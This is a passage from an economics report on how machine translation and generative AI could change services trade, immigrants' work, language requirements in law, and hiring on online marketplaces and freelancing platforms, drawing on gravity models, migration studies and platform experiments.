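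| Assumed hourly pay | Jobs that $18.3 billion pays for | Extra jobs if trade grows 22% | Extra jobs if trade grows 49% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.34 (Indian technician) | 3.91 million | 0.85 million | 1.90 million |
| $5 ($10,000 a year) | 1.83 million | 0.40 million | 0.89 million |
| $41.51 (American computer worker) | 0.22 million | 0.05 million | 0.11 million |

The bottom row gives a rough idea of how many jobs Europe could lose. At the average American wage for computer occupations, the same $18.3 billion would employ only about 220,000 people, so Europe could lose far fewer jobs than are gained abroad. The difference depends on productivity. If Indian workers get as much done in an hour as European ones, each job gained in India could replace one in Europe. If they cost less only because they get less done, the loss would be closer to the bottom row. The EU has roughly 200 million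 workers, so the loss with the higher coefficient would be between 0.05% and 1% of jobs. It would be smaller if some of the extra imports were services that European firms would not otherwise have bought.

The 2019 trade values are old, but updating them makes little difference. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Trade in services with India* (2024) puts EU imports of other business services from India in 2019 at $11.22 billion, much less than the $18.32 billion in the calculation. One total may include the United Kingdom, which was still a member that year. Trade has grown since. Statistics Netherlands' *Imports from India have more than doubled in four years* (2026) reports that Dutch imports of all services from India rose by more than 66% between 2020 and 2024, to €6.6 billion. If the lower EU figure grew by the same percentage, it would now be about $18.7 billion, close to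 the figure in the calculation. This is consistent with the Council of the EU's *EU-India trade*, which puts EU imports of all services from India at €37.9 billion in 2025. Indian pay has also risen since 2019, which proportionally lowers the estimated number of jobs.

A bigger problem is that many buyers already use English with Indian suppliers. Ireland is one of the EU's largest importers of Indian services, but translation would add nothing there because the two countries share English. Dutch companies presumably buy much of their Indian consulting in English too. For the United States, the calculation gives no extra Indian jobs.

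The calculation also holds wages fixed. If European firms hired hundreds of thousands more Indians, pay in India would rise and some of the advantage of hiring there would disappear. Baldwin and Dingel note that their distance experiment overstates the effect for this reason. The same is true of the language calculation.

The coefficients vary widely between groups of countries. For other business services, the coefficient is 0.396 in one group and 0.197 in another, and the standard errors of about 0.03 are too small for chance to explain the difference. For IT in the EU and OECD countries, the effect is zero, possibly because programmers work in English almost everywhere. For all services between 1995 and 2006, the coefficient within the EU is −0.331, which would mean that a shared language reduces trade by 28%. That is hard to believe. Few EU countries share a language, and most of those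 that do are neighbors, so the equation may not separate the effect of language from that of closeness. Baldwin and Dingel suggest that differences in the mix of services and errors in the data may explain the variation between groups.

The estimates don't suggest that a shared language was losing its value. For all services in the EU and OECD countries, the coefficient on a shared language rose from 0.089 in 1995–2006 to 0.205 in 2005–2019. Baldwin and Dingel warn against reading much into this, because the kinds of services that countries trade changed over the period. Neural translation also arrived only near the end of the period.

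The largest error may come from multiplying existing trade. The Indian services that Europeans buy today are mostly ones that work in English. Imports from India of office work done entirely in Danish are close to zero, so a 49% increase would add almost nothing. If translation opens up work that nobody has traded before, the prediction will not include it.

### A model in which a small change moves many jobs

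In Baldwin and Dingel's version of the gravity model, a 10% fall in costs raises trade by the same percentage whether trade is large or tiny, so modest changes can't have dramatic effects. They knew this made a reassuring answer inevitable, so they built a second model in which modest changes can have dramatic effects.

The model has a rich country and a poor country, and many service tasks. The rich country's workers are more productive at every task, but by different amounts. Who does a task depends on three numbers. R is the rich country's wage divided by the poor country's. T is the trade-cost factor, as in the gravity equation. P is how many times more productive the rich country's workers are at the task. The poor country can sell the task to the rich one if P is less than R/T. The rich country can sell it to the poor one if P is more than R × T. If P is in between, each country does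 the task for itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how a tipping point arises. Suppose wages are ten times as high in the rich country as in the poor one, and rich-country workers are between 5.5 and 6 times as productive at all ordinary office tasks, with the tasks spread evenly over that range. They are much further ahead in a few sophisticated tasks, such as designing financial products.

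| Trade-cost factor | Poor country can sell tasks with P below | Share of ordinary office tasks it can sell | Rich country can sell tasks with P above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | none | 20 |
| 1.8 | 5.6 | about a tenth | 18 |
| 1.6 | 6.25 | all | 16 |

The first cut in costs does little, but a second cut of the same size exposes every ordinary office task to foreign competition. The rich country's exporters gain only the few tasks with a 16- to 20-fold lead.

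Baldwin and Dingel call this pattern a hockey stick, with ordinary tasks as the long straight handle and sophisticated ones as the blade. They attribute it to differences in how fast services change. When a technique stays the same for decades, people everywhere learn it, and the gap between countries becomes similar from one task to the next. The rich country keeps a special lead only in services that change quickly. This explanation is plausible, but they present no measurements of it and say that checking it would take a lot of work.

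In the model, trade in goods largely sets the wage gap. Without trade in goods, wages would adjust until the poor country could sell at least some services. Even with it, wages move somewhat. If cheaper trade reduced the wage ratio in the invented example from 10 to 9, the poor country's limit at the lowest trade cost would be 5.6 instead of 6.25, and only a quarter of ordinary tasks would be exposed. Workers in the rich country would keep more of the work but earn less relative to workers in the poor country. The model can't predict unemployment because it assumes that everyone finds a job.

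### Workers who could export more

The two models also predict different gains for rich countries. In the gravity model, lower trade costs raise exports and imports by the same percentage, while in the hockey-stick model rich countries export a little more and import a lot more.

Workers in high-wage countries already export many of these services. Eurostat reports that the EU sold €385.1 billion of other business services to the rest of the world in 2024 and bought €427.7 billion. Eurostat's country shares imply that the deficit with the United States was about €43 billion, as large as the whole deficit. The EU's trade with countries other than the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland was nearly balanced, with about €162 billion of exports and €158 billion of imports. If translation raised both by 22%, exports would rise by about €35 billion and imports by about €34 billion.

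In 2024 the United States ran trade surpluses of $76.2 billion in research and development and $72.4 billion in professional and technical services, according to the US International Trade Commission. The Coalition of Services Industries (2026), which lobbies for American service exporters, says services exports support 6.2 million American jobs, 3.4 million of them in services that companies can deliver digitally. Lobby groups have reason to count generously, and "support" is a loose term, but even half that number would far exceed the losses in the language calculation. Trade with India also goes both ways, with the United States selling it $42.9 billion of services in 2025 and buying about $47.5 billion, according to the US trade representative's *India Trade Summary*.

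A country with its own language may gain less from exports than the gravity model predicts, because machine translation would remove a barrier that mostly keeps foreigners out. Danish engineers can already sell abroad in English, but an Indian who doesn't know Danish can't yet write letters for a Danish insurer. The gains and losses would also go to different people. An architect in Osaka might win clients in Brazil while a bookkeeper there loses work to Manila.

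### What could tell the two models apart

The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about ordinary office tasks that countries don't yet trade. In the gravity model, poorer countries are relatively good at some of these tasks and bad at others, so falling costs move the tasks abroad gradually. In the hockey-stick model, poorer countries are about equally far behind in nearly all of them, so most become worth moving at about the same time.

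The most direct test would be to give the same tasks to workers in rich and poor countries and measure how long they take and how good the results are. If the productivity gap were similar for bookkeeping, claims handling and letter-writing, the hockey stick would look more likely. Current trade data aren't detailed or consistent enough to answer the question. Statistics on American jobs distinguish more than 800 occupations, but statistics on services trade between countries use only about a dozen categories, and even the totals conflict. The Reserve Bank of India counts $108.3 billion of software and outsourcing exports to the United States in the year to March 2025, more than twice what USTR's figures imply for American imports of all services from India. Different definitions, such as whether to count Indian staff working in American offices, could explain part of the discrepancy.

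In Baldwin and Dingel's own results, the effect of distance in the G20 sample depends heavily on a group of countries that are close together. This is weak evidence that costs don't have the same percentage effect everywhere, which is the gravity model's main assumption, but it doesn't show that the hockey stick is right.

The American experience may be the best evidence available. If translation became perfect, Danish office workers would be about as exposed to Indian competition as American ones already are. American office jobs have been open to English-speaking workers abroad for decades, and no tipping point has appeared. According to *Imports of services* (2025), from the Federal Reserve's FRED database, American imports of other business services rose from $290 billion in 2020 to $401 billion in 2024, or about 8% a year before adjusting for inflation, while remote work became routine.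 The comparison isn't perfect, because translation would also let in competitors who speak neither English nor Danish, and because offshoring costs in the United States may not have fallen far enough yet to reach a tipping point.

Growth in India's software and outsourcing exports to countries that don't speak English would be an early sign of change. Nearly three-quarters of these exports still go to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while 5.3% go to East Asia, including Japan and Korea. In the year to March 2025, exports to the United States grew by 5%, to East Asia by 9% and to Europe outside the United Kingdom by 11%. Exports to the United Kingdom grew fastest, by 19%, which translation can't explain.

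## Migration records and language requirements at work

Immigrants to Denmark can do jobs that can't be done from abroad, such as laying bricks, cooking or lifting patients, but not knowing Danish still limits which of these jobs they get. Censuses and labor force surveys record people's country of birth and occupation, so economists can see how immigrants and native speakers divide the work and estimate how this affects native speakers' pay.

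### Why native speakers move into jobs that involve talking

Economists disagree about how much immigration has lowered the pay of Americans with little schooling. Studies of the whole country estimated that it cut the wages of workers without a high school diploma by 4 to 5% between 1980 and 2000, while studies that compared cities or states found almost no effect. Peri and Sparber (2009), in *Task Specialization, Immigration, and Wages*, attributed the small effect largely to language.

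In this model, people with a high school education or less do a mix of manual and communication tasks. A Mexican immigrant is about as good as an American at carrying bricks but worse at dealing with customers in English. When many such immigrants arrive, manual work becomes plentiful and its pay falls, while communication work becomes relatively scarce and its pay rises. Americans then gain by moving to jobs that involve more talking and writing.

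To test this, Peri and Sparber scored occupations using the O*NET survey. Their communication score averages four ratings, for speaking, listening, reading and writing. Their manual score averages 19 ratings of strength, coordination and dexterity. Each rating, from 0 to 1, is the share of American workers in 2000 whose jobs needed less of the skill. Immigrants' share of less-educated workers generally rose most in occupations that need little communication.

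| Occupation | Communication score | Manual score | Rise in immigrants' share of less-educated workers, 1970–2000 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial managers | 0.83 | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| Cashiers | 0.38 | 0.73 | 12.0 |
| Cooks | 0.32 | 0.67 | 19.9 |
| Roofers | 0.01 | 0.64 | 26.4 |
| Drywall installers | 0.00 | 0.72 | 24.2 |

They then compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia at each census from 1960 to 2000, using the equation

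log(C/M) = g × F + (state term) + (year term) + error

C and M are the average communication and manual scores of less-educated native workers, adjusted for traits such as age and gender. F is immigrants' share of the hours that less-educated people work. Immigrants may pick states where jobs are changing anyway, which would distort the estimate of g. So Peri and Sparber used only the part of immigration that they could predict from where Mexicans lived in 1960 and each state's distance from the Mexican border.

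Peri and Sparber estimated that when immigrants' share of less-educated work rises by 10 percentage points, the ratio of communication to manual work among natives rises by about 3.7%. This is a small shift. A state that started at 0.60 would move to 0.62, while the ratio is 0.16 for an assembler of electrical equipment and 3.12 for someone who sells financial services. Nearly all of the change came from natives doing more communication, with only a slight drop in their manual work. The same rise in immigrants' share increased the ratio by about 6.3% for Black workers and 2.0% for others. For workers over 40, Peri and Sparber couldn't distinguish the shift from zero.

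A simulation estimated how immigration affected natives' pay in the 1990s, when it added 9% to the less-educated workforce and 6% to the college-educated one. If immigrants and natives had been interchangeable, less-educated natives would have lost 1.2% of their pay. Because the two groups did different work and natives shifted further toward communication, the simulated loss was 0.3%. In Arizona, where far more immigrants arrived, specialization reduced the loss from 8.2% to 5.7%. In New York, it turned a loss of 0.7% into a gain of 0.9%.

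The difference, 0.9% of pay, roughly measures what language protection was worth to these workers. In the model, natives would bear the full 1.2% loss if software made immigrants as good at communicating in English as they are. Earlier immigrants would gain, because they compete most directly with newcomers and the software would let them move into better-paid communication jobs too.

The figure is probably too high for the number of immigrants who came in the 1990s. Peri and Sparber had no data on how well anyone spoke English and inferred it from people's occupations. Immigrants may also end up on building sites because they lack an American diploma, a license, contacts or legal status, and translation software provides none of these. But English is a weak barrier by international standards, and a Syrian in Denmark is less likely to have learned some Danish at school than an immigrant to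 the United States is to have learned some English.

### The same pattern in Europe

D'Amuri and Peri (2012), in *Immigration, Jobs and Employment Protection*, repeated the analysis for 15 Western European countries from 1996 to 2010. In the 11 countries with complete records, the foreign-born share of the population grew from under 8% to almost 14%. They divided each country's workers into ten groups by age and education and checked whether natives in the groups that received more immigrants moved toward complex jobs.

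They report that when the immigrant share of a group doubles, the ratio of complex to manual and routine tasks in natives' work rises by 5 to 6%. Their main coefficients, 0.058 to 0.074, imply slightly less, about 4 to 5%. The actual rise in immigration would then have raised the ratio by 3 to 4% over 14 years. Natives' employment didn't change significantly. The shift toward complex tasks was larger in countries where firms can hire and fire easily, especially for less-educated workers. It slowed during the recession after 2007 but did not stop.

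D'Amuri and Peri also calculated that doubling the immigrant share raises natives' pay by 0.7%. This estimate counts only what natives gain by moving to more complex jobs and leaves out any fall in pay for those who stay in manual ones.

The European study is weaker evidence about language than the American one. Its "complex" jobs need reasoning as well as communication, and it applies American job ratings to 21 broad occupations. When D'Amuri and Peri also allowed for permanent differences between every group in every country, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Still, the main estimates in both studies are modest and point in the same direction.

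### How much language affects where people move

Language may also keep some immigrants from coming at all. Adserà and Pytliková, in *The role of language in shaping international migration*, collected yearly figures on migration from 223 countries to 30 members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, between 1980 and 2010. They scored each pair of languages by how many branches of the language family tree they share. Danish and Turkish score 0, Danish and Polish 0.1, and Danish and Swedish 0.7. Two countries with the same language score 1.

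They found that migration to a country with the same official language is about 20% higher than to one with an unrelated language, after allowing for income, unemployment, distance, colonial ties and the number of compatriots already there. Other ways of measuring the distance between languages gave figures from 14 to 35%. According to IZA World of Labor's *Language and culture as drivers of migration*, a typical difference in language matters about a tenth as much as a typical difference in income per person. Language matters less for English-speaking destinations, probably because many migrants know some English before they leave.

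These estimates imply that roughly 17 million more people, or 16%, would have moved to the 30 countries over the period if software had made every foreign language as easy as one's own (a score of 1 for every pair of countries). The true number would be lower because most governments limit visas. Of the 110 million or so people who did move, some 40 million went to a country with an unrelated official language, and another 45 million to one whose language is related to their own only at the level of the broadest language family.

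EU citizens may work in any member state without a visa, but only 3.3% of those of working age lived in another member state in 2020. In *What Makes Us Move, What Makes Us Stay*, Sprenger (2024) found that linguistic distance strongly reduced migration between 28 member states from 1998 to 2018. Cultural distance did not seem to, whether measured by surveys of values or by how close people like to stand to each other. A Spanish engineer may not think a modest raise in Copenhagen is worth years of Danish lessons, so translation software might increase migration within Europe by more than the worldwide average suggests.

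Not all of the language effect comes from difficulty in communicating, though. Sprenger cites research by Falck and others showing that between 2000 and 2006 Germans moved more often between regions whose dialects had been similar in the 1880s. Nearly all Germans understand standard German, so the similarity in dialect presumably reflects shared habits and old ties.

### What immigrants gain by learning the language

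Immigrants who learn the local language show what happens when the language barrier falls for people already in the country. *Language Skills and Earnings* (Bleakley and Chin, 2004) used the fact that immigrants who came to the United States as small children speak better English as adults than those who came as teenagers, because young children learn languages more easily. It found that better English raised adult wages, in large part because children who know English get further in school. Translation software that a person starts using at 30 can't make up for that lost schooling.

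Language courses for adults are a closer comparison. Denmark improved its Danish classes for refugees who received their status on or after January 1, 1999. In a 2020 paper, Arendt, Peri and three colleagues compared refugees who received their status before and after that date. Those with better classes earned more, though only after the classes had ended, and the gain lasted. They also got more schooling and were more likely to work in complex jobs. In France, Lochmann, Rapoport and Speciale found in 2019 that more hours of classes made new immigrants more likely to be working or looking for work.

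So the Danish refugees moved toward the kind of work that native speakers had moved into elsewhere in Europe. Governments have been paying to reduce this part of language protection for decades, and few people call it a threat to local workers. Translation software might have some of the same effect sooner, and would help most in the first years after arrival, before people have had time to learn the language.

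Machine translation could also slow migrants' learning of the national language. Adserà and Pytliková found that linguistic distance deters migrants less where many people who speak their language already live. In such communities, newcomers can work without the national language and feel less pressure to learn it. Phone translation may have a similar effect, making it easier for migrants to get a first job but harder to move on to a better one.

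### Working through translation software

No published study seems to have measured whether immigrants who use translation software get different jobs or better pay. A hypothetical example can help show where to look for an effect. Suppose an immigrant gets as much done as a native speaker on tasks that need no language but only half as much on tasks that do, and translation software raises that half to 90%.

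| Job | Share of time that needs the language | Output without software, compared with a native speaker | Output with software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaner | 10% | 95% | 99% |
| Home carer | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| Receptionist | 80% | 60% | 92% |

Immigrants already work as cleaners, and translation software barely changes that, but it changes a lot for the other two jobs. Minimum wages and union agreements in much of Europe stop employers from paying an immigrant 40% less than a colleague, so without the software an employer would hire someone else as a receptionist.

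An AI system might also do the receptionist's job alone. A home carer has to be in the house, so neither an AI system nor a remote worker abroad can take the job, but an immigrant using a phone to translate might. This suggests that immigrants who rely on machine translation will compete with local workers mainly in jobs that combine physical work with some conversation, such as care, nursing, construction and restaurant work. Many of these jobs are hard to fill, which would reduce the effect on local workers' pay.

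Half and 90% are guesses, and 90% could be far too high for some tasks. A carer can type a note about a patient in Tagalog and paste the translation into the record. Conversation is harder because a person with dementia may not follow a voice from a phone, and a two-second delay is too long when someone shouts a warning on a scaffold. In 2024 the US health department issued rules that required a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts for patients, which takes away much of the saving.

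Immigrants also often need unusual combinations of languages, such as Tigrinya and Danish. The OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) reports that the number of language pairs that software could translate rose from about 16,000 in 2019 to 150,000 in 2022. Weber's warning about pairs of small languages still applies, since software may translate a supported pair poorly.

### Employers who ask for a language

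Most language requirements come from employers. In an OECD count of online job advertisements in 2022, an average of 37% in the EU named a language as a requirement, with 51% in Denmark and 19% in Finland. Many advertisements leave out the local language because employers take it for granted. In France, 98% of advertisements were written in French or asked for it, and in Germany the figure for German was 96%. The count has flaws. For example, it finds that only 9% of Swiss vacancies need French, which looks too low for a country with a large French-speaking region.

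An employer who now requires French can drop the requirement once a worker with a translation app does the job well enough, so this kind of protection can disappear without any change in the law.

### Jobs for which the law requires the language

EU law generally forbids member states to keep out workers from other member states, but it allows language requirements that the nature of a job makes necessary. For regulated professions, such as medicine, nursing and teaching in many countries, the 2005 directive on professional qualifications requires people who qualified in another member state to know the languages they need for their work. Authorities may check this after they recognize the qualification, and the check must be proportionate.

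A translation app can't satisfy the directive's language requirement, because the professional must know the language. German medical chambers, for example, test foreign doctors by having them interview a patient, write up the case and discuss it with a colleague, all in German. But the directive requires only the language knowledge that is "necessary" for the job. If hospitals come to rely on translation software for records, a foreign nurse could argue that a demanding written test is no longer proportionate.

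In the Groener case (1989), the European Court of Justice upheld a language requirement that had little to do with communication. Anita Groener, a Dutch woman who taught art part-time at a college in Dublin, applied for a permanent full-time post. The post required a certificate in Irish, and she failed the oral exam, though she would have taught in English. The Court accepted the rule because Ireland may promote its national language through its schools, as long as the requirement is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. Better translation doesn't affect such a rule, because its purpose is to have teachers who know Irish. The judgment concerned teaching posts in public vocational education, so it gives little support to a government that wants to require a language throughout the private sector.

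The Angonese case (2000) limited the proof of language skills that employers may demand. A private bank in Bolzano, a mostly German-speaking province in northern Italy, accepted only a certificate issued by the local authorities as proof of bilingualism. Roman Angonese was bilingual but didn't have the certificate. The Court ruled that an employer may require a certain level of a language but has to accept other proof of it. Under the ruling, a bank may still require applicants to know both languages themselves, which would exclude those who rely on a translation app, but it doesn't have to.

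France's Toubon law of 1994 covers nearly all private-sector employees, but it regulates documents and doesn't require workers to pass a language test. Employment contracts must be in French, and so must most documents that employees need for their work, except those from abroad. In 2006 an appeal court in Versailles penalized the French subsidiary of GE Medical Systems for giving its staff software and manuals in English. The law protects people who know only French from employers who would rather work in English. Machine translation makes the law cheaper to obey, and the law doesn't stop an immigrant from reading the French manual through a translation app.

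Under Quebec's 1977 Charter of the French Language, the professional orders that license nurses, engineers and others may give permits only to people whose French is good enough for the profession, and using a translation app doesn't meet this requirement. For other jobs, the law mainly puts duties on firms. Since June 2025, firms with 25 to 49 employees have had to register with the province's language office, as larger ones already did, and show that French is in general use at work. A warehouse worker can still rely on a translation app, but a firm where many people do so might have trouble showing that French is in general use.

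Quebec also forbids employers to demand a language other than French unless the job requires it and they have taken all reasonable steps to avoid the demand. A worker who knows only French could argue that translation software is such a step. If that argument succeeded, machine translation would help workers who know only French compete with bilingual Quebecers, even though it also weakens their advantage over immigrants.

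### How far these rules protect workers

Legal language requirements cover a minority of jobs. Koumenta and Pagliero estimated from a 2015 survey that about a fifth of EU workers need a license, and many licenses, such as an electrician's, depend mainly on technical skill. But licensed workers include nurses, doctors and teachers, who spend much of the day talking to people in person. Without the language rules, translation software would open these jobs to immigrants, so the rules matter more than the number of workers they cover suggests.

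Governments can also tighten or loosen language rules quickly. American regulations have long required truck drivers to know enough English to talk to officials and understand road signs. In 2016 the federal agency for truck safety told inspectors to stop taking drivers off the road for breaking this rule. In 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to enforce it again, and the agency told inspectors not to let drivers use phone apps or interpreters during the interview, because these could hide poor English. Inspectors have since taken thousands of drivers off the road. A health ministry short of nurses could just as easily issue guidance that lets them use translation apps.

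## Platform experiments with automatic translation

Trade and migration records cover decades, during which language barriers change slowly. An online marketplace can lower a barrier in a day by turning on a new translation system. If only some customers get the system, economists can compare what the two groups buy or, on freelancing platforms, whom they hire.

### The eBay study

In 2014 eBay began replacing Bing Translator with its own system. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) estimated in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* that the change raised American exports on the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 10.9%.

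eBay had already put the fixed parts of its website, such as category names, into Spanish. The new system handled text that changes all the time. From May 2014 it turned buyers' Spanish searches into English to find matching listings, and from July it showed the titles of those listings in Spanish. For the search "ropa femenina", Bing had produced "clothes female" and the new system produced "women's clothing". It translated phrase by phrase using statistics, with rules for leaving brand names and numbers alone.

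eBay's automatic translation improved moderately. eBay had three linguists review translations of the 500 most common searches and counted a translation as acceptable if at least two accepted it. The share of acceptable translations rose from 84.4% to 91.4%, according to the 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. For Spanish item titles, it rose from 82% to 90%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

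It is reasonable to credit the software with the extra sales. Buyers didn't have to install or learn anything, so an effect should appear soon after the switch. In the year before, American sales to these countries had moved in step with sales to the rest of the world. The number of new buyers registering in Latin America also did not grow unusually fast, as it might have if eBay had advertised more there at the time.

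| Comparison | Measure | Estimated rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish-speaking Latin America against other countries, 6 months before and after | Items sold | 17.5% |
| The same, 12 months before and after | Items sold | 20.9% |
| The same, 6 months before and after | Dollars | 13.1% |
| eBay exports against all US exports to the same countries, 6 months before and after | Dollars | 11.8% |
| Listings with long titles against listings with short ones (published estimate) | Items sold | 10.9% |

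The 17.5% combines the effects of translated searches and translated titles, according to the online appendix to *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019). The published estimate covers only the titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected better translation to matter more for longer titles, so they compared long titles with short ones. Sales rose by 1.06% for each additional word, or 10.9% for a title of just over ten words.

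Comparing listings by title length also helps separate the effect of translation from that of another change around the same time. In May 2014 eBay launched its Latin American site in local languages and currencies, as Digital Commerce 360's *eBay enters Latin America* (2014) reported. Prices in a familiar currency should help a listing whether its title is long or short, so the launch probably inflates the 17.5% estimate but not the 10.9% estimate. However, the 10.9% estimate is too high if some buyers merely switched from listings with short titles to listings with long ones.

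The VoxEU reply to Baldwin raised the same problem of diverted sales for the comparison between countries. The fourth row of the table shows the result of a test that used total American exports in the categories eBay sells as the comparison group. eBay handled only about 1.4% of those exports, too little for diverted sales to change the total much. The estimated effect was 11.8% instead of 13.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant, so diverted sales can't explain much of the effect.

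eBay's other launches that year gave similar results. British and Irish exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9%. Exports from English-speaking countries to Russia rose by 17.1%, but Russia annexed Crimea shortly after that launch and sanctions followed, so this figure is less reliable.

### How large the eBay effect is

Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the 10.9% was equivalent to "making the world 26 percent smaller" for the goods in the study. The comparison relies on an estimate by Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues (2016), in *There Goes Gravity*, that sales on eBay rise by about 3.5% when distance falls by 10%. If d is the cut in distance that would raise sales by 10.9%, then

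(1 − d)^(−0.351) = 1.109,

which gives a d of about 0.26. The working paper used simple division on its own figure for dollar sales, 13.1/0.351, and arrived at 37.3%. The exact formula would have given about 30%.

The comparison with distance makes the software's effect seem larger than it is. Lendle and colleagues found that distance had a 65% smaller effect on eBay trade than on total trade in the same goods. In ordinary trade, cutting distances by about 10% would therefore have the same effect as the new software had on eBay.

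According to the working paper, sales of clothing, antiques and other products that vary from item to item grew 18.7%, while sales of standardized products like phones and books grew 12.5%. Sales of items under $10 grew 19.3%, and sales of items over $200 grew 13.4%. Experienced buyers, who had spent at least $2,500 on eBay in the previous year, bought 11.5% more, while other buyers bought 17.6% more.

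A simple model explains the pattern. A buyer purchases an item if

w − p − s > 0,

where w is what the item is worth to the buyer, p is the price, and s is the trouble of finding and understanding a foreign listing. Suppose prices leave buyers with 30% of an item's worth, and that puzzling out an English title feels like losing $5. Someone who values an item at $10 stands to gain $3 and won't bother. Someone who values an item at $100 gains $30 and buys it anyway. Software that removes the $5 adds a sale only in the first case.

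Buyers also gained from lower prices, which fell by about 4% on average, possibly because American sellers competed harder with one another. As a result, the number of items sold rose faster than their value. The data cover American exports but not the sales of Mexican or Colombian shops, so the study can't show how much of the growth came at the expense of local businesses, which is the figure that matters for workers in those countries.

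### Online retail since generative AI

The eBay system predates neural translation. The best evidence on newer software comes from Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025). *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* analyzes seven randomized experiments that one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform sells to more than 100 countries in about 20 languages. Four of the experiments involved language directly.

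| What the AI did | Customers in the experiment | What the comparison group got | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translated searches and worked out what the buyer meant (Arabic, Japanese, Polish) | 1.85 million | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions (five languages, including English) | 4.77 million | Human descriptions, where they existed | Sales up 2.1% |
| Answered questions before a purchase, in all languages | 45,000 | A message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
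| Translated live chats between customers and Filipino agents | About 200,000 | The same service in English | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

The search experiment is the closest to eBay's, but its effect is much smaller, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to nearly 6%. Earlier software may already have captured the easiest gains, since the comparison group was getting usable translations by 2024. But the two experiments ran on different platforms, and the search trials lasted only nine days per language, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show diminishing returns. The gain from product descriptions isn't purely a language effect, because nearly half of the platform's own products previously had little or no text.

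The live chat experiment is the most relevant to jobs. The platform already employed agents in the Philippines to help customers who didn't speak English. The agents wrote in English, which these customers could barely understand, but the platform used them because native-speaking agents for each market cost about three times as much. So the language barrier had not kept this work in the customers' countries. Translation made customers somewhat happier with the agents who already had the jobs.

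Fang and colleagues don't compare the Filipino agents with native speakers, so it is unclear whether translation closed the whole gap in quality. The satisfaction figure comes from the company's own analysts, who reported no margin of error. One researcher worked for the company during the project, and two others consulted for it.

The same company was meanwhile testing a chatbot that needed no human agent. In follow-up experiments, the chatbot's service was about as good as that of human staff. Customers who got the chatbot with a human as backup spent 11.5% more than customers who got only humans, though the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. The chatbot replaced nobody at first, because the company had not offered help before purchases of its own products. But a firm whose software can answer questions in every language has little reason to hire people for that work later, in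 Manila or elsewhere.

A brief search found no randomized test of automatic dubbing or of translated customer reviews. A test of dubbing would be useful because people have limited time to watch video. When a Korean viewer watches an American cooking video dubbed into Korean, a Korean cook has probably lost a view, whereas the Mexican who bought a cheap ring on eBay might otherwise have bought nothing. Dubbing software also directly automates the work of Korean voice actors.

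### Freelancers who write weak English

Freelancing platforms sell labor, so evidence from them bears more directly on jobs. Freelance translators lost work to ChatGPT, and *AI and Jobs* (2023) estimates that their earnings fell by about 30% relative to those of freelancers in construction design. But a programmer or designer who writes weak English might gain from the same software.

*Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) reports on a study of Upwork, where clients and freelancers mostly deal in English. Cao and Li compared native and non-native English speakers on the platform in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Work on the platform was declining, but the non-native speakers lost less of it and also won contracts with bigger budgets.

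Cao and Li then ran the same test on data from a year earlier, as if ChatGPT had come out in November 2021. If only ChatGPT was closing the gap, this test should have found no effect, but it found a substantial one.

| Gain of non-native over native speakers | Around ChatGPT's release | Same test one year earlier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
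| Average earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |

Non-native speakers were already catching up before ChatGPT, and Cao and Li acknowledge that their main figures may overstate its effect. Assuming the earlier trend would have continued, ChatGPT added about 2% to non-native speakers' earnings and almost nothing to their number of jobs. The last column is a new calculation, and it is rough because the trend might have sped up or slowed down without ChatGPT.

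Even the 2% may not come from better English. ChatGPT took work from people who write for a living, and if writers were more common among native speakers, native speakers would have fallen behind even if non-native speakers hadn't improved. The benefits also didn't clearly go to those with the weakest English, since fluent non-native speakers were the ones who formed more ties with clients in rich countries such as the United States and Australia. In administrative support and customer service, where workers talk with people all day, the change in client feedback was mixed.

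In the experiment reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), jobseekers randomly assigned software help with writing their resumes were hired more often than those without it. The help improved spelling most for non-native English speakers. Their hires did not increase more than those of native speakers, but the estimates for separate groups are too imprecise to rule out a moderately larger gain.

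### What clients do when every application reads well

AI writing tools may lose their value to job applicants as more applicants use them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a bid and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs with bids from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to pay attention to proposals, because workers who put more effort into them were also more likely to finish the job.

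In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. As such tools spread, clients became much less willing to pay extra for a tailored proposal, and a good proposal no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

Cui, Dias and Ye also used data from Freelancer.com in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). They found that the platform's tool helped weaker writers most and made clients more likely to respond. But the link between a tailored letter and a response weakened by 51%, and clients began to rely more on workers' past reviews.

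Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals to simulate what happens when they carry no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Clients could no longer tell who was good, so they chose by price, and more able workers tend to ask for slightly more. Ratings and other visible facts about workers didn't help much, since they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

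The simulation is an extreme case, but newer data suggest something similar. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied Upwork contracts before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the skills and experience described in workers' profiles became worse predictors of client demand after the release, while hourly rates became better predictors.

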